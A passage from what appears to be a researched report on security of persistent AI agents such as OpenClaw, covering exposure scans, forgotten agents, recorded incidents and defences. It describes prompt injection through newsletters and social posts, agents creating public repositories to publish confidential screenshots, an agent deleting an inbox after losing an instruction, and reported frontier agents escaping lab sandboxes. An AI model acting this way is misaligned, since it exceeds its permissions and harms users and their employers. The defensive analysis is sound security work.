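CrowdStrike also looks for DNS requests, the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address. A lookup of openclaw.ai suggests that someone on that computer uses the agent, and other lookups show which AI models it may be using. But just reading the project's website causes the same lookup. On a home network, the employer doesn't see the request unless the computer has the company's software or sends its traffic through the company's network.

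A list of OAuth approvals is more useful for unmanaged devices because approvals are tied to the account, so the company can see that somebody approved an app for their work mailbox without knowing which computer the app runs on. The list doesn't include browser sessions or many API keys. Microsoft's search for risky apps also returns only those with high privileges, so an employee who gave the agent narrow access may be harder to find.

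For a while, OpenClaw agents also broadcast their computer's name, open ports and internal file paths to the local network. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) describes how they did this in January using mDNS, which lets devices on a local network find each other. The broadcasts could have helped an office spot an agent on a visitor's laptop, or a stranger spot one on the same café Wi-Fi.

Companies can also scan their own internet addresses from outside. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, points out that such a scan doesn't cover an agent on an employee's personal cloud account. Of these methods, only asking employees could cover every device. Sonnen argues that people will answer honestly only if they don't expect punishment. That seems right, but employees who have forgotten about an agent still won't report it.

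### Counting agents from the internet

Companies that scan the whole public internet provide a much larger set of measurements. By default, OpenClaw's control page accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, lists three ways the page becomes public anyway: misconfigured Docker (software that runs programs in containers), installation on a cloud server, or the user's deliberate choice.

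Censys sells tools for finding exposed systems. SecurityScorecard, another security vendor, began its own count soon afterwards and described it in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) gives later counts, made using the search engines Shodan and ZoomEye. Later counts also appear in two articles on Censys's annual report, Pogorelec's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) and Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026).

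| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–28 January | Modat | Control pages found by web search | 635 |
| 31 January | Censys | Control pages, by page title | 21,639 |
| Early February | Infosecurity Magazine, from SecurityScorecard | Exposed instances | 40,214 |
| February, peak | CyberDesserts, from SecurityScorecard | Exposed instances, by features of their responses | 135,000 |
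| 24 March | VentureBeat, from Cato Networks | A live Censys search, query not given | Almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys | Software identified as OpenClaw on four ports | 63,070 |
| 7 April | Pogorelec, from Censys | Control panels | 85,478 |
| May | Cyera | Public servers on Shodan and on ZoomEye | About 65,000 and 180,000 |
| July | Sabin, from Censys | Control panels | More than 54,000 |

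Some of the differences between counts reflect real growth. Censys found two exposed panels in mid-January and more than 21,000 by the end of the month. But the counting method can matter as much as the date. Modat found 1,487 computers that announced OpenClaw by mDNS, but could reach a control page from the internet on only 88 of them. Counting all 1,487 as "exposed agents" would give a total about seventeen times as high as counting only the 88.

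Exposure counts also depend on the unit counted and the search terms used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses. The numbers differ because one address can host several instances. Censys's January search looked for the names Moltbot and Clawdbot in page titles. The project had been renamed OpenClaw the day before the count, so the search would have missed any page that already had the new name.

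One of Cyera's two figures for May is almost three times the other. The search engines may scan different ports, recognise the software differently, or keep old results for different lengths of time. Adding the figures together would probably count many servers twice.

The highest number in the table, 500,000, is the least reliable. Etay Maor of Cato Networks got it from a search of Censys data during an interview with VentureBeat, and said that the total had almost doubled in a week. A search of the same data a week later found 63,070 instances, and Censys itself counted 85,478 panels a week after that. If all three numbers measured the same thing, more than 80% of the instances would have disappeared within days. Maor's search probably matched something broader than working agents. *ASTELD* still repeated his number in August.

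CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March. This is doubtful because it compares SecurityScorecard's peak with a search of Censys data, and Censys's own counts rose between January and April. The later fall of roughly 37%, from 85,478 in April to about 54,000 in July, is better supported because both numbers are Censys counts of control panels.

During the same period, exposure of AI software in general increased. Censys counted 267,915 addresses with at least one of 44 AI products in July 2026, up 63% from October 2025. OpenClaw came second to n8n, a program for automating work between services, with 113,926 servers. n8n also stores credentials for the services it connects. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the median n8n server was about four months behind the latest version. A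 company that searches only for OpenClaw may therefore miss a larger store of tokens.

These totals are approximate. An earlier Censys preview listed more than 294,000 addresses and 43 products, about 10% more than the final report. The growth rate was nearly the same in both versions, which suggests that such scans measure trends better than totals.

### What an exposed address doesn't prove

An exposed control page isn't necessarily open to strangers. Most of the pages that Censys could reach in January still required a token. As Hinton notes, Censys's annual report warns that exposure alone doesn't prove a system is vulnerable or compromised.

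Estimates of how many instances were vulnerable also vary. Infosecurity Magazine reported SecurityScorecard's figure as 63% of observed deployments, while SecurityScorecard's own article gives 35.4%. The lower figure may cover only flaws that let an attacker run code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 12,812 instances with such flaws, which would be 32% of the 40,214.

SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances, or 1.4%, to earlier breach activity. This is a reason to investigate them, but it doesn't prove that anyone had broken into the agents. Cloud companies reassign internet addresses, so the earlier activity may have involved a previous customer. At least one of the control pages that Modat found was a honeypot, a decoy used to watch attackers.

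The scans also can't distinguish between the four cases. CyberDesserts found about half of its 63,070 instances on the clouds of the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. An address there doesn't indicate whether the customer is a business or a hobbyist, or whose mailbox the agent reads. Thousands of the machines also ran database software, but the scan couldn't show whether the databases held real data.

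An agent that never appears in a scan can still be dangerous. Scans usually miss an agent on a Mac mini at home, which is normally behind a router that blocks incoming connections, and they usually miss the agents that some users reach through private tunnels. Closing the port is worthwhile because it keeps strangers away from the control page, but the agent still reads the mail that strangers send and still has the company's tokens. Scans are therefore least informative about agents on employees' own devices, which are also the hardest for employers to see.

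### Agents that nobody uses any more

Measurements from inside companies are incomplete in other ways. According to VentureBeat, CrowdStrike's software detects about 160 million instances of more than 1,800 AI applications on its customers' computers. These include ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the counts don't show how many persistent agents there are or how many the employers approved.

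The most detailed workplace figures come from an October 2026 report by Arrakis Security. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an analysis of thousands of agents in the working systems of Arrakis's customers over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days, but these inactive agents kept their credentials and connections.

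The 44% is stronger evidence of neglect than the 76%. Some agents run only once a quarter, so a 60-day gap can be normal, but a quarterly agent should run at least once in 180 days. An agent that has been idle that long might still exist for a rare event such as an annual audit.

A forgotten agent is less exposed than the mail sorter in that it isn't reading anything. But an unsigned request from outside the company would start about a quarter of the dormant agents. In some cases, anyone who knew the right web address could start the agent, which would then run with all its old access. Of all the agents, active and dormant, 22.9% had at least one insecure trigger of this or a similar kind.

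Nineteen percent used keys or tokens that never expired and were written into their settings. This figure may overlap with the one for insecure triggers, so the two shouldn't be added together.

Arrakis also found that 70% of the agents had a sensitive connection, but it counted AI services and marketing platforms as sensitive, as well as cloud storage. Of the agents with such a connection, 99.4% had no "verified" protection against data leaks on it, though some may have had protection that Arrakis couldn't verify.

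Arrakis, a security firm, analysed its own customers, who may have unusually many agents or be more careful than most companies. The sample includes only agents in systems that the customers let Arrakis examine, so it is unlikely to include many on employees' home computers.

Maor calls abandoned agents "ghost agents" and wants companies to treat them like departing staff, by recording who is responsible for each one and having a procedure to remove its access. Tal Baron, the CEO of Arrakis, similarly attributes the dormant agents to the fact that nobody owns them in most companies. At home, the owner is obvious, but the employer may not know there is anything to remove. An employee who tries OpenClaw for a weekend and then unplugs the Mac mini has stopped the agent but has not revoked the work API keys on its disk.

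## What harm has been recorded?

Exposed control pages, forgotten tokens and software flaws give attackers opportunities but aren't losses in themselves. The recorded cases fall into four classes, depending on what has been established about each.

| Class | What counts | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed loss | Somebody took data, credentials or money, or an agent destroyed data | A break-in at a hosting company, hijacked Claude sessions, one user's stolen OpenClaw files, an erased home folder |
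| Exposure without known misuse | People without permission could have seen the data | Moltbook's database, 13,000 screenshots, secrets in Claude Code's settings, the passwords reported in November, an internal leak at Meta |
| Attempted attack | A real attacker tried, with no known success | The wallet-draining post on Moltbook |
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers tested their own set-up | CrowdStrike's Discord bot, a test with simulated publishing tasks |

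Malicious skills are harder to place. The ClawHavoc skills carried working malware, but researchers counted the skills and not the victims.

### A stolen token at Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed in April 2026 that an intruder had reached its internal systems through an AI tool an employee used. The tool was Context.ai's AI Office Suite, whose agents built documents and presentations and could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel was not a customer.

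The attack appears to have started with an ordinary infostealer, Lumma Stealer, which Trend Micro says infected Context.ai in about February. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment, hired CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one affected customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

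According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account and used it to take over the employee's Vercel account. This gave the attacker access to customers' environment variables, settings in which applications often keep API keys and database passwords. The attacker decrypted the variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel gives no total, but says the attack affected a limited subset of customers and a small number of accounts it identified later. It told customers to replace the credentials and warned that deleting a project would not be enough, because the stolen keys might still open other systems. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

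The attacker stole a token that an agent service was storing, and the token's broad permissions made the next steps possible. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai describes any deception of a language model. Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings seem to have let an employee grant such broad access, while Vercel cites the compromise of Context.ai's app. Both are probably right, since either narrower permissions or better-protected tokens could have limited the damage. Vercel also warned that the app's compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organisations.

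A similar theft in June did not involve an AI agent. Klue, a market-intelligence platform, stored OAuth tokens for its customers' sales databases. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the break-in to 11 June. By the time Klue warned its customers on 13 June, the attacker had collected tokens for the sales services Salesforce and Gong and begun querying customers' data. A *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, describes a continuing extortion campaign against the affected organisations.

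One victim of the Klue breach, the security firm Huntress, lost business contacts, price quotes and other sales data, but no passwords or payment card details, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*. Klue's tokens served the same purpose as those a managed assistant stores, so an agent vendor could suffer the same kind of theft. The attacker needed at most two days, which leaves customers little time to revoke access.

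### Infostealers that take agent files

In February 2026, Hudson Rock, which sells information about infostealer infections, reported that malware had copied an OpenClaw user's files from an infected computer. The stolen files included:

- the configuration file, with the user's email address and the Gateway's access token;
- a private key that the user's device uses to identify itself to OpenClaw;
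- the agent's persona and memory files.

The malware found the agent's folder through a general search for sensitive file types and folder names. It had no function specific to OpenClaw, so users can lose their agent's credentials to criminals who aren't targeting OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer in use since 2018.

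The theft is confirmed, but Hudson Rock reports no later misuse. An attacker could use the Gateway token to connect remotely only if the Gateway were reachable from outside. Hudson Rock's warning of a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity comes from its own AI system's assessment of what an attacker could do with the files. A single infection can't show how common such thefts are.

Misuse did follow in a larger case in August, when Anthropic began signing users out of Claude because infostealers had copied their login sessions (Help Net Security, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). The malware included Vidar and, on a small number of Macs, Atomic Stealer, which ClawHavoc also delivered. Attackers could use up the victims' paid allowance and run up further charges. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed the payment cards on file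 and refunded the charges it could link to the thefts (Engadget, *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*). Anthropic also warned users that the malware would still be on their computers, where it could presumably steal the next session too.

One user, De Swardt, got back £44.49 (about $60), according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage*. This is the only individual sum in these reports. The thieves took browser sessions, not an agent's saved files, so they did not compromise an agent runtime. But a persistent agent can depend on the same account, and OpenClaw's setup looks for existing Claude logins.

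Such sessions are easy to obtain. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyses data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which somebody released on a Telegram channel on 2 August. The data contained thousands of session tokens that still worked. Okta has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells identity protection, but the finding fits Anthropic's account of general-purpose malware that collects whatever logins it finds.

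### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, left 1.5 million agent tokens open to anyone on the internet, the largest number in this field. The cloud-security firm Wiz found them at the end of January 2026. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the firm's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and, within minutes, found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads.

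Such a key can safely be public if the database restricts which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database had no such restrictions, so the key gave full access. Besides the tokens, the researchers could read 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

The database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million tokens, or roughly 88 agents each, and nothing prevented a person from registering agents in bulk. A token worked only on Moltbook, so someone who had one could post and send messages as the agent but could not use it to open the owner's mailbox. The private conversations posed a risk beyond Moltbook because some contained OpenAI API keys, which would let a thief use OpenAI's services at the owner's expense.

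The researchers could also change the database. Moltbook's first repairs protected the private tables, but anyone could still edit any post, and Wiz altered one to prove it. An attacker could have planted an instruction in a popular post. That is a more serious danger than the loss of Moltbook tokens because many of the agents reading the post may hold credentials for other services.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook completed the last of four fixes at 01:00, less than three hours later. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed. It reports no misuse but doesn't say whether anyone checked for earlier access. Jamieson O'Reilly had independently found the same flaw, and one of the two discoveries took only minutes, so others may have accessed the data too.

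The wallet-draining post on Moltbook was an attempted attack, and there is no public evidence that any agent followed its instruction. CrowdStrike mentions the post in one sentence and doesn't say who found it, quote the text or report a loss. The attacker could have posted it without using the database flaw, because Wiz found that people could easily publish posts as if they were agents. If the post named a receiving address on a public blockchain, anyone with the text could check whether payments arrived.

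### Leaks without an attacker

Agents have also disclosed data while trying to do what their users asked. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, September 2026) reports a leak affecting more than 300 organisations. The screenshots included customer billing records and an internal payments console.

The cause was that GitHub's command-line program could not attach images. Developers wanted before-and-after pictures with each proposed change to their code. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that agents worked around the problem by creating a new public repository, uploading the screenshots there and linking to them from the private proposal. The security company Glow, which found the images, reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory. Its test agent wrote that the images had to be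 somewhere reviewers could see them, "so I created a new public repo".

The agents were using the developers' valid GitHub access. Glow found that 93% of the cases were in repositories under employees' personal usernames, where a company that checks only its own repositories would not see them. Tools that search for leaked secrets also usually read text, not pictures. Denying the agents permission to create public repositories would have prevented the leak, even if the agent misjudged the task.

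Another leak came from the "don't ask again" option in Claude Code. When a developer chooses it while approving a command, Claude Code saves the command in a settings file, including any password it contains. Some developers have published that file along with their project. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these files and another 1,160 in older versions of projects, shared settings and saved agent conversations.

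That makes 2,282, but *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) gives Apiiro's total as 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. The higher figure may include places that the other two don't cover. Both totals count exposed secrets, not thefts.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reported that 3.2% of the code changes made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of those made by people alone, according to TFiR. The difference doesn't prove that Claude Code caused the extra leaks, because developers who use it may work on different projects or connect more services that need keys.

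### The password leak reported in November

Another case appeared on 22 November. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review and instead read all of the computer's environment variables, leaking live passwords. TechRadar, which published the article, used the agent's supposed confession, "I leaked secrets", in the headline. It also mentioned tokens for a personnel system and repeated behaviour over ten sessions.

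The story probably came from a vendor. TechRadar tagged the article with the security company NordLayer and its product AI Scout, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that NordLayer supplied it. A story about an agent quietly reading passwords helps to sell AI Scout, which Udinmwen (2026), in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*, had presented a month earlier as a way for companies to see their employees' AI tools, prompts and agents in one place.

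The confession is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible admission whether or not it is true. A record of the commands the agent ran would be much stronger evidence. The word "leaked" is also ambiguous, since it may mean only that the passwords reached the model's provider. That would be a real exposure, but much less serious than publishing them. This report therefore counts the case as an exposure rather than a confirmed loss.

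The sequence of events is still plausible. Akhond and colleagues reconstructed a similar one from a Reddit report about OpenClaw, using invented secrets. A user asks the agent to debug a project, the agent looks through configuration files and environment settings, and its reply includes the credentials it found. They present this as an illustration, not a confirmed incident.

### Bad advice and deleted files

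An agent can also cause harm by giving bad advice that a person acts on. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta followed an internal agent's faulty guidance and made sensitive company and user data visible to employees who should not have had access. The exposure lasted about two hours, according to *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026). Requiring human approval for the agent's actions might not have prevented this, because a person carried out the steps.

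Accidental deletion has the weakest evidence of any of the confirmed losses. The evidence comes from Docker, which sells sandboxes that would limit the damage. Docker's series on what it calls real incidents with coding agents includes one involving a command that erases the user's entire home folder.

Revoking a token stops a thief but doesn't restore deleted files, so the user also needs a backup that the agent can't reach. Deletion is less of a risk with the mail sorter, because the user can recover a wrongly discarded newsletter from the trash for a while.

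A laboratory test suggests that accidental disclosure may be common when agents can publish. The data-security company Cyberhaven gave five AI models simulated business tasks, and the agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). But Cyberhaven chose the tasks and sells data protection, so 87% is not an estimate of how often agents leak data at work.

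### Why misuse can go unnoticed

The Vercel case shows how hard it is to recognise a stolen token. Context.ai knew about the intrusion in March and had hired a leading forensic firm, but did not connect it with stolen tokens until a month later. The theft happened on Context.ai's systems and the misuse on Vercel's, so each company had only part of the evidence. The token looked valid to Google because an employee had approved it.

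An agent's actions can also look like a person's. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built inside sales systems and project trackers often run on employees' credentials and escape the usual checks on devices and identities. If an attacker misuses such an agent, an investigator could reasonably record the incident as a compromised employee account, which would leave it out of any count of agent breaches.

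The Klue attackers wrote to their victims to demand payment, and Claude users could see their allowance draining while they weren't using it. Someone who quietly reads the mail sorter's inbox gives the user no such sign, so the user may never connect a fraudulent invoice with a token stolen months earlier.

Even a recognised case may stay private. A home user who finds an odd message in the sent folder will probably revoke the agent's token without reporting the incident. Companies often have to report a loss of personal data, but they may not have to say publicly that an agent was involved. A leak of internal plans may not require a public notice.

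Counting news reports can also make the harm look larger than it is. At least three outlets covered the hijacked Claude sessions, and two others gave different totals for Apiiro's discovery, so a count of reports would show at least five cases instead of two.

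## Which protections are recommended, and how well do they work?

Microsoft's Defender researchers assume that an agent that reads outside content and installs add-ons will eventually process something malicious. Their minimum posture for people who still want to run OpenClaw therefore concentrates on limiting the damage and recovering from it:

1. Run the agent only on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer that nobody uses for daily work.
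2. Give it accounts and tokens of its own, and only non-sensitive data.
3. Check its saved instructions regularly for unexpected rules and newly trusted sources.
4. Back up its working state, so that a rebuild is quick.
5. Reinstall it regularly, and rebuild it immediately after any suspicious behaviour.

For companies, the researchers also recommend narrow permissions, short-lived tokens, limits on outbound traffic, and logging. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's IMDA, also recommends requiring human approval for risky actions and keeping credentials hidden from the agent. Each measure blocks only some steps of an attack.

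### A separate machine

A virtual machine has its own operating system and disk, so a program inside it normally can't read the files of the computer it runs on. If the mail sorter installs a malicious skill there, an infostealer will find the agent's credentials but not the user's saved passwords, SSH keys or tax returns.

Containers are a weaker barrier because they share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. IMDA warns that containers alone may not be enough, although it wrongly gives virtual machines as an example of containers. Stronger barriers can fail too. According to NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported in the summer of 2026 that frontier agents had gone beyond their intended boundaries. The reported behaviour included escaping from a lab environment to the open internet. These agents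 were running with reduced model safeguards.

Pirch and colleagues ran the best independent test of how much protection a sandbox adds. They tried 16 attacks on each of four runtimes, using malicious skills and messages from other people in contact with the agent. They restored a clean copy of the machine before each test and monitored the operating system to see whether the forbidden action occurred. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

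All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw with its recommended default settings. Eleven worked on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw inside the OpenShell sandbox. NemoClaw stopped attempts to overwrite the agent's program, change its configuration, read environment variables, collect stored credentials and fetch arbitrary web pages. It did not stop one user from reading another's data, a skill from tampering with the agent's memory, or the agent from messaging strangers. The test dates from May 2026, and both products have changed since.

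The sandbox protected the host well, but it doesn't protect the mailbox, which is on Google's servers. The agent reaches the mailbox by sending Google a token, which Google accepts whether the request comes from a laptop, a virtual machine or a thief's computer. If an agent in a virtual machine follows the instruction hidden in the newsletter, it sends out the password-reset messages just as it would on the user's everyday computer. The attack doesn't require escaping the virtual machine, because the agent uses a connection it needs for its normal work.

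### An account of its own

An agent's effect on a mailbox depends on the agent's identity and permissions. A dedicated identity, which is an account created only for the agent, lets an investigator distinguish the agent's actions from a person's and lets an administrator cut off the agent without locking out an employee.

Giving an agent its own account limits the damage from an attack only if that account has less access than the user's. If a company creates an account called "mail-agent" and gives it full access to an employee's mailbox, the logs will show more clearly which actions were the agent's, but an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can still read and send as much mail as before.

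*From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* (Zavodchik and Ganor, 2026) recommends separate credentials for each service, so that a stolen calendar token doesn't also open the mailbox. Zavodchik and Ganor work for Akamai, which sells security services, but their advice doesn't require an Akamai product. IMDA similarly suggests using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one "all-powerful" agent.

Microsoft's researchers also recommend requiring administrator approval for powerful OAuth permissions. Such a rule might have prevented the Vercel break-in, where an employee had used a work account to grant an outside AI tool "Allow All" access.

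Short-lived tokens help against theft, but not against misuse through an agent that keeps renewing them.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's reach

An agent can use a credential without having it. OpenClaw's optional secret proxy works this way for some API keys, and OpenShell, the sandbox under NemoClaw, applies the idea more broadly. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes the steps:

1. The user registers a credential with OpenShell's gateway, which is outside the sandbox.
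2. The agent receives a placeholder, a meaningless string, in place of the credential.
3. The agent puts the placeholder in a request to an online service.
4. A proxy checks that the network rules allow this program to contact this destination, and that the credential is bound to the destination's host, port and path.
5. If both checks succeed, the proxy inserts the real credential and forwards the request. If the credential isn't bound to that destination, the proxy refuses the request and records a security finding.

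The gateway can also store a refresh token and use it to obtain new access tokens, so the refresh token never has to enter the sandbox. This goes further than OpenClaw's own SecretRefs, which don't cover OAuth refresh tokens.

The path check could be especially useful for the mail sorter. A user could bind the Gmail token only to the addresses for reading mail, moving it to the trash and creating drafts. The proxy would then block requests to send mail, even though the token allows sending. Unlike the read-only switch in gog, this rule would also apply to other programs in the sandbox, because none of them has the token. But Gmail isn't among OpenShell's listed credential types, so the user would have to write a custom profile and use a mail program that works with placeholders.

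The proxy helps browser agents much less, because it doesn't insert credentials into cookies. Like OpenClaw's proxy, it can't stop a site from repeating a key in its reply.

NVIDIA argues that keeping the raw credential out of the agent's reach creates a stronger boundary than narrowing its scope. This is true for theft, since the attacker has nothing to copy, but a narrow scope protects better against misuse through the agent. An agent that holds only a placeholder for a broad mail token can still forward every message, whereas a read-only token prevents forwarding through Gmail even if it is exposed. A user who can manage both protections should use them together.

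### Limits on outbound traffic

The mail sorter needs to reach Google, the model's provider and the chat service that delivers the summary. If it can't reach anything else, a malicious skill can't send stolen files to an unknown server or download a second program from one. IMDA prefers a proxy to a simple firewall allowlist, because a proxy can also inspect, log and rate-limit requests. The agent must not be able to change the proxy's rules.

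Checking an address before the agent connects isn't enough. OpenClaw's security roadmap of May 2026 explains that the program looks up a website's network address once for the check and again for the connection. An attacker who controls the site can change the address between the two lookups, so that the agent connects to a private machine. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, like those in OpenShell's file access.

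OpenClaw's Proxyline component routes OpenClaw's traffic through a proxy of the user's choice, which decides whether to allow each connection as it is made. The developers acknowledge that other programs started by the agent can bypass Proxyline. NemoClaw prevents more of these bypasses because its sandbox enforces rules from outside the agent. The sandbox blocks outbound connections by default, and the user can approve or deny requests as they arrive.

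The main weakness is the list of permitted destinations. When the mail sorter forwards a password-reset message, its request goes to Google, which is on the list, and Google delivers the message to the attacker. An agent can leak data through chat services in a similar way. Every runtime that Pirch and colleagues tested, including NemoClaw, sent messages to people it had no reason to contact. An agent that researches topics on the web can't work with a short list.

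Trend Micro's related objection is that OpenShell doesn't inspect the messages agents send each other through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so a compromised agent can still pass harmful text to the next one. Trend Micro sells security products, but its objection follows from how a sandbox works, since a network rule can block a destination without analyzing the message.

### Asking the user first

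An agent may not follow an instruction to ask before it acts. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a widely reported case in which a user told OpenClaw not to delete any emails. During a long task, the runtime compressed the conversation to make room and dropped that instruction, and the agent deleted the whole inbox. IMDA therefore recommends approval steps that the system enforces, so that the agent cannot act until somebody agrees.

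An enforced approval before every outgoing email would stop the newsletter attack if the user noticed the strange recipient, but the agent could still read private mail or save a planted instruction in its notes. Requiring approval also conflicts with the purpose of a persistent agent, which is to work while the user is asleep or busy. The mail sorter could not send a message until somebody was there to approve it.

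People also stop reading approval requests when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent acted without a prompt, for example because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", which allows everything. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run. These are reports of failures, so they don't show how often approval prevents harm.

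A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts by letting the agent act freely inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This depends on the sandbox being configured correctly. It also doesn't help determine whether an email should be sent, because the email's effects are outside the sandbox.

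Zavodchik and Ganor also recommend that confirmation requests explain what led to the action. "Send this message, as requested in a newsletter?" would alert far more users than "Send email?" The agent's earlier actions matter because a series of reasonable steps can end badly. In a case study by Deng and colleagues, an agent given a simple request for a security check changed the firewall and stopped services until the system was unreachable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences.

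OpenClaw's developers acknowledge approval fatigue. Their roadmap describes a parser that looks inside nested commands, so that a harmless-looking outer command can't hide a deletion. They are also experimenting with approvals that take the current task into account. OpenAI's Codex already has a feature, Auto Review, that replaces the human reviewer at the sandbox boundary with a second AI agent. This saves time, but the second agent is also a language model and could make mistakes.

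Users shouldn't rely on OpenClaw's list of secure defaults without checking their own settings. According to the project's trust page in May, OpenClaw denied unlisted commands unless the user approved them, but this is no longer the default. OpenClaw's built-in security audit can help, but Pirch and colleagues got malicious code past it. One of its checks detected a call to a dangerous function only if the call was written on a single line.

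### Filters that watch the agent

A runtime filter, or guard, examines the text an agent reads or the action it is about to take, and blocks what looks like an attack. The guard may be a list of forbidden patterns or another language model. Guards can detect a suspicious request to a permitted destination, which a network rule can't, but they can also block legitimate work.

*CT0* (2026) measures both effects on AgentDojo, the benchmark of tasks with injected instructions. The researchers tested each guard on 32 tasks with two fixed attacks, for a total of 64 attacked runs per guard. S1 and S2 are two versions of their own guard.

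| Guard | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 64 (25%) | 23 of 32 (72%) | 42 of 64 (66%) |
| S1 | 4 of 64 (6%) | 13 of 32 (41%) | – |
| S2 | 2 of 64 (3%) | 22 of 32 (69%) | – |
| Fixed patterns | 0 of 64 | – | 18 of 64 (28%) |

The pattern filter has a perfect security score, but with it the agent completed less than half as many tasks under attack as it did without it. S1 also reduced the number of completed tasks, from 23 to 13. S2 is clearly the best of the three because it stopped most attacks and the agent completed only one fewer task. But the test is small, and with two successful attacks in 64 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

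Other guards let many more attacks through. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), attacks on Claude Code running the model GLM-5 still succeeded 41% to 49% of the time with a guard called TS-Guard. In one of the paper's comparisons, TS-Guard also reduced task completion from 75.7% to 70.3%. The drop in task completion can be small. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), agents under attack completed 93% of their legitimate tasks on average without the researchers' defences and 89% with them.

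Poorly fitted rules can make an agent almost useless. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that agents completed 1,778 of 2,000 benchmark tasks (88.9%) with SecureClaw's protection, but only 74 (3.7%) with a competing tool, Faramesh. SecureClaw's researchers supplied the rules for Faramesh, whose developers might have written rules that worked better. SecureClaw also gives the model reference numbers instead of sensitive content, much as OpenShell gives it placeholders instead of keys.

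These results come from different models, tasks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the guards. They show why a vendor's claim that its product "blocks 97% of attacks" is incomplete without the number of ordinary tasks the agent can still complete.

### Monitoring, revocation and rebuild

Monitoring finds attacks that the other measures have missed. For an agent with a memory, monitoring covers its notes as well as its actions. Microsoft's researchers advise looking for changes in behaviour from one run to the next. Zavodchik and Ganor recommend restricting who can write to the agent's persona and memory files and comparing the files with a known good version. The comparison is easy for a persona file that rarely changes, but harder for notes that the agent updates every day. *ZoneClaw* (2026) proposes dividing the memory into zones so that text from outside doesn't become a standing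 instruction.

An agent shouldn't be able to edit its own logs. In Pirch and colleagues' tests, attackers could tamper with the logs of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not those of Nanobot, a much smaller runtime. IMDA noted in May that OpenClaw kept its logs by default in a temporary folder that the computer clears when it restarts. A company should send the logs to another machine as the agent writes them.

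Even a quick alarm can come too late for mail that an attacker has already copied, so monitoring is more useful against slow attacks.

Once somebody has noticed an attack, the order of the response matters:

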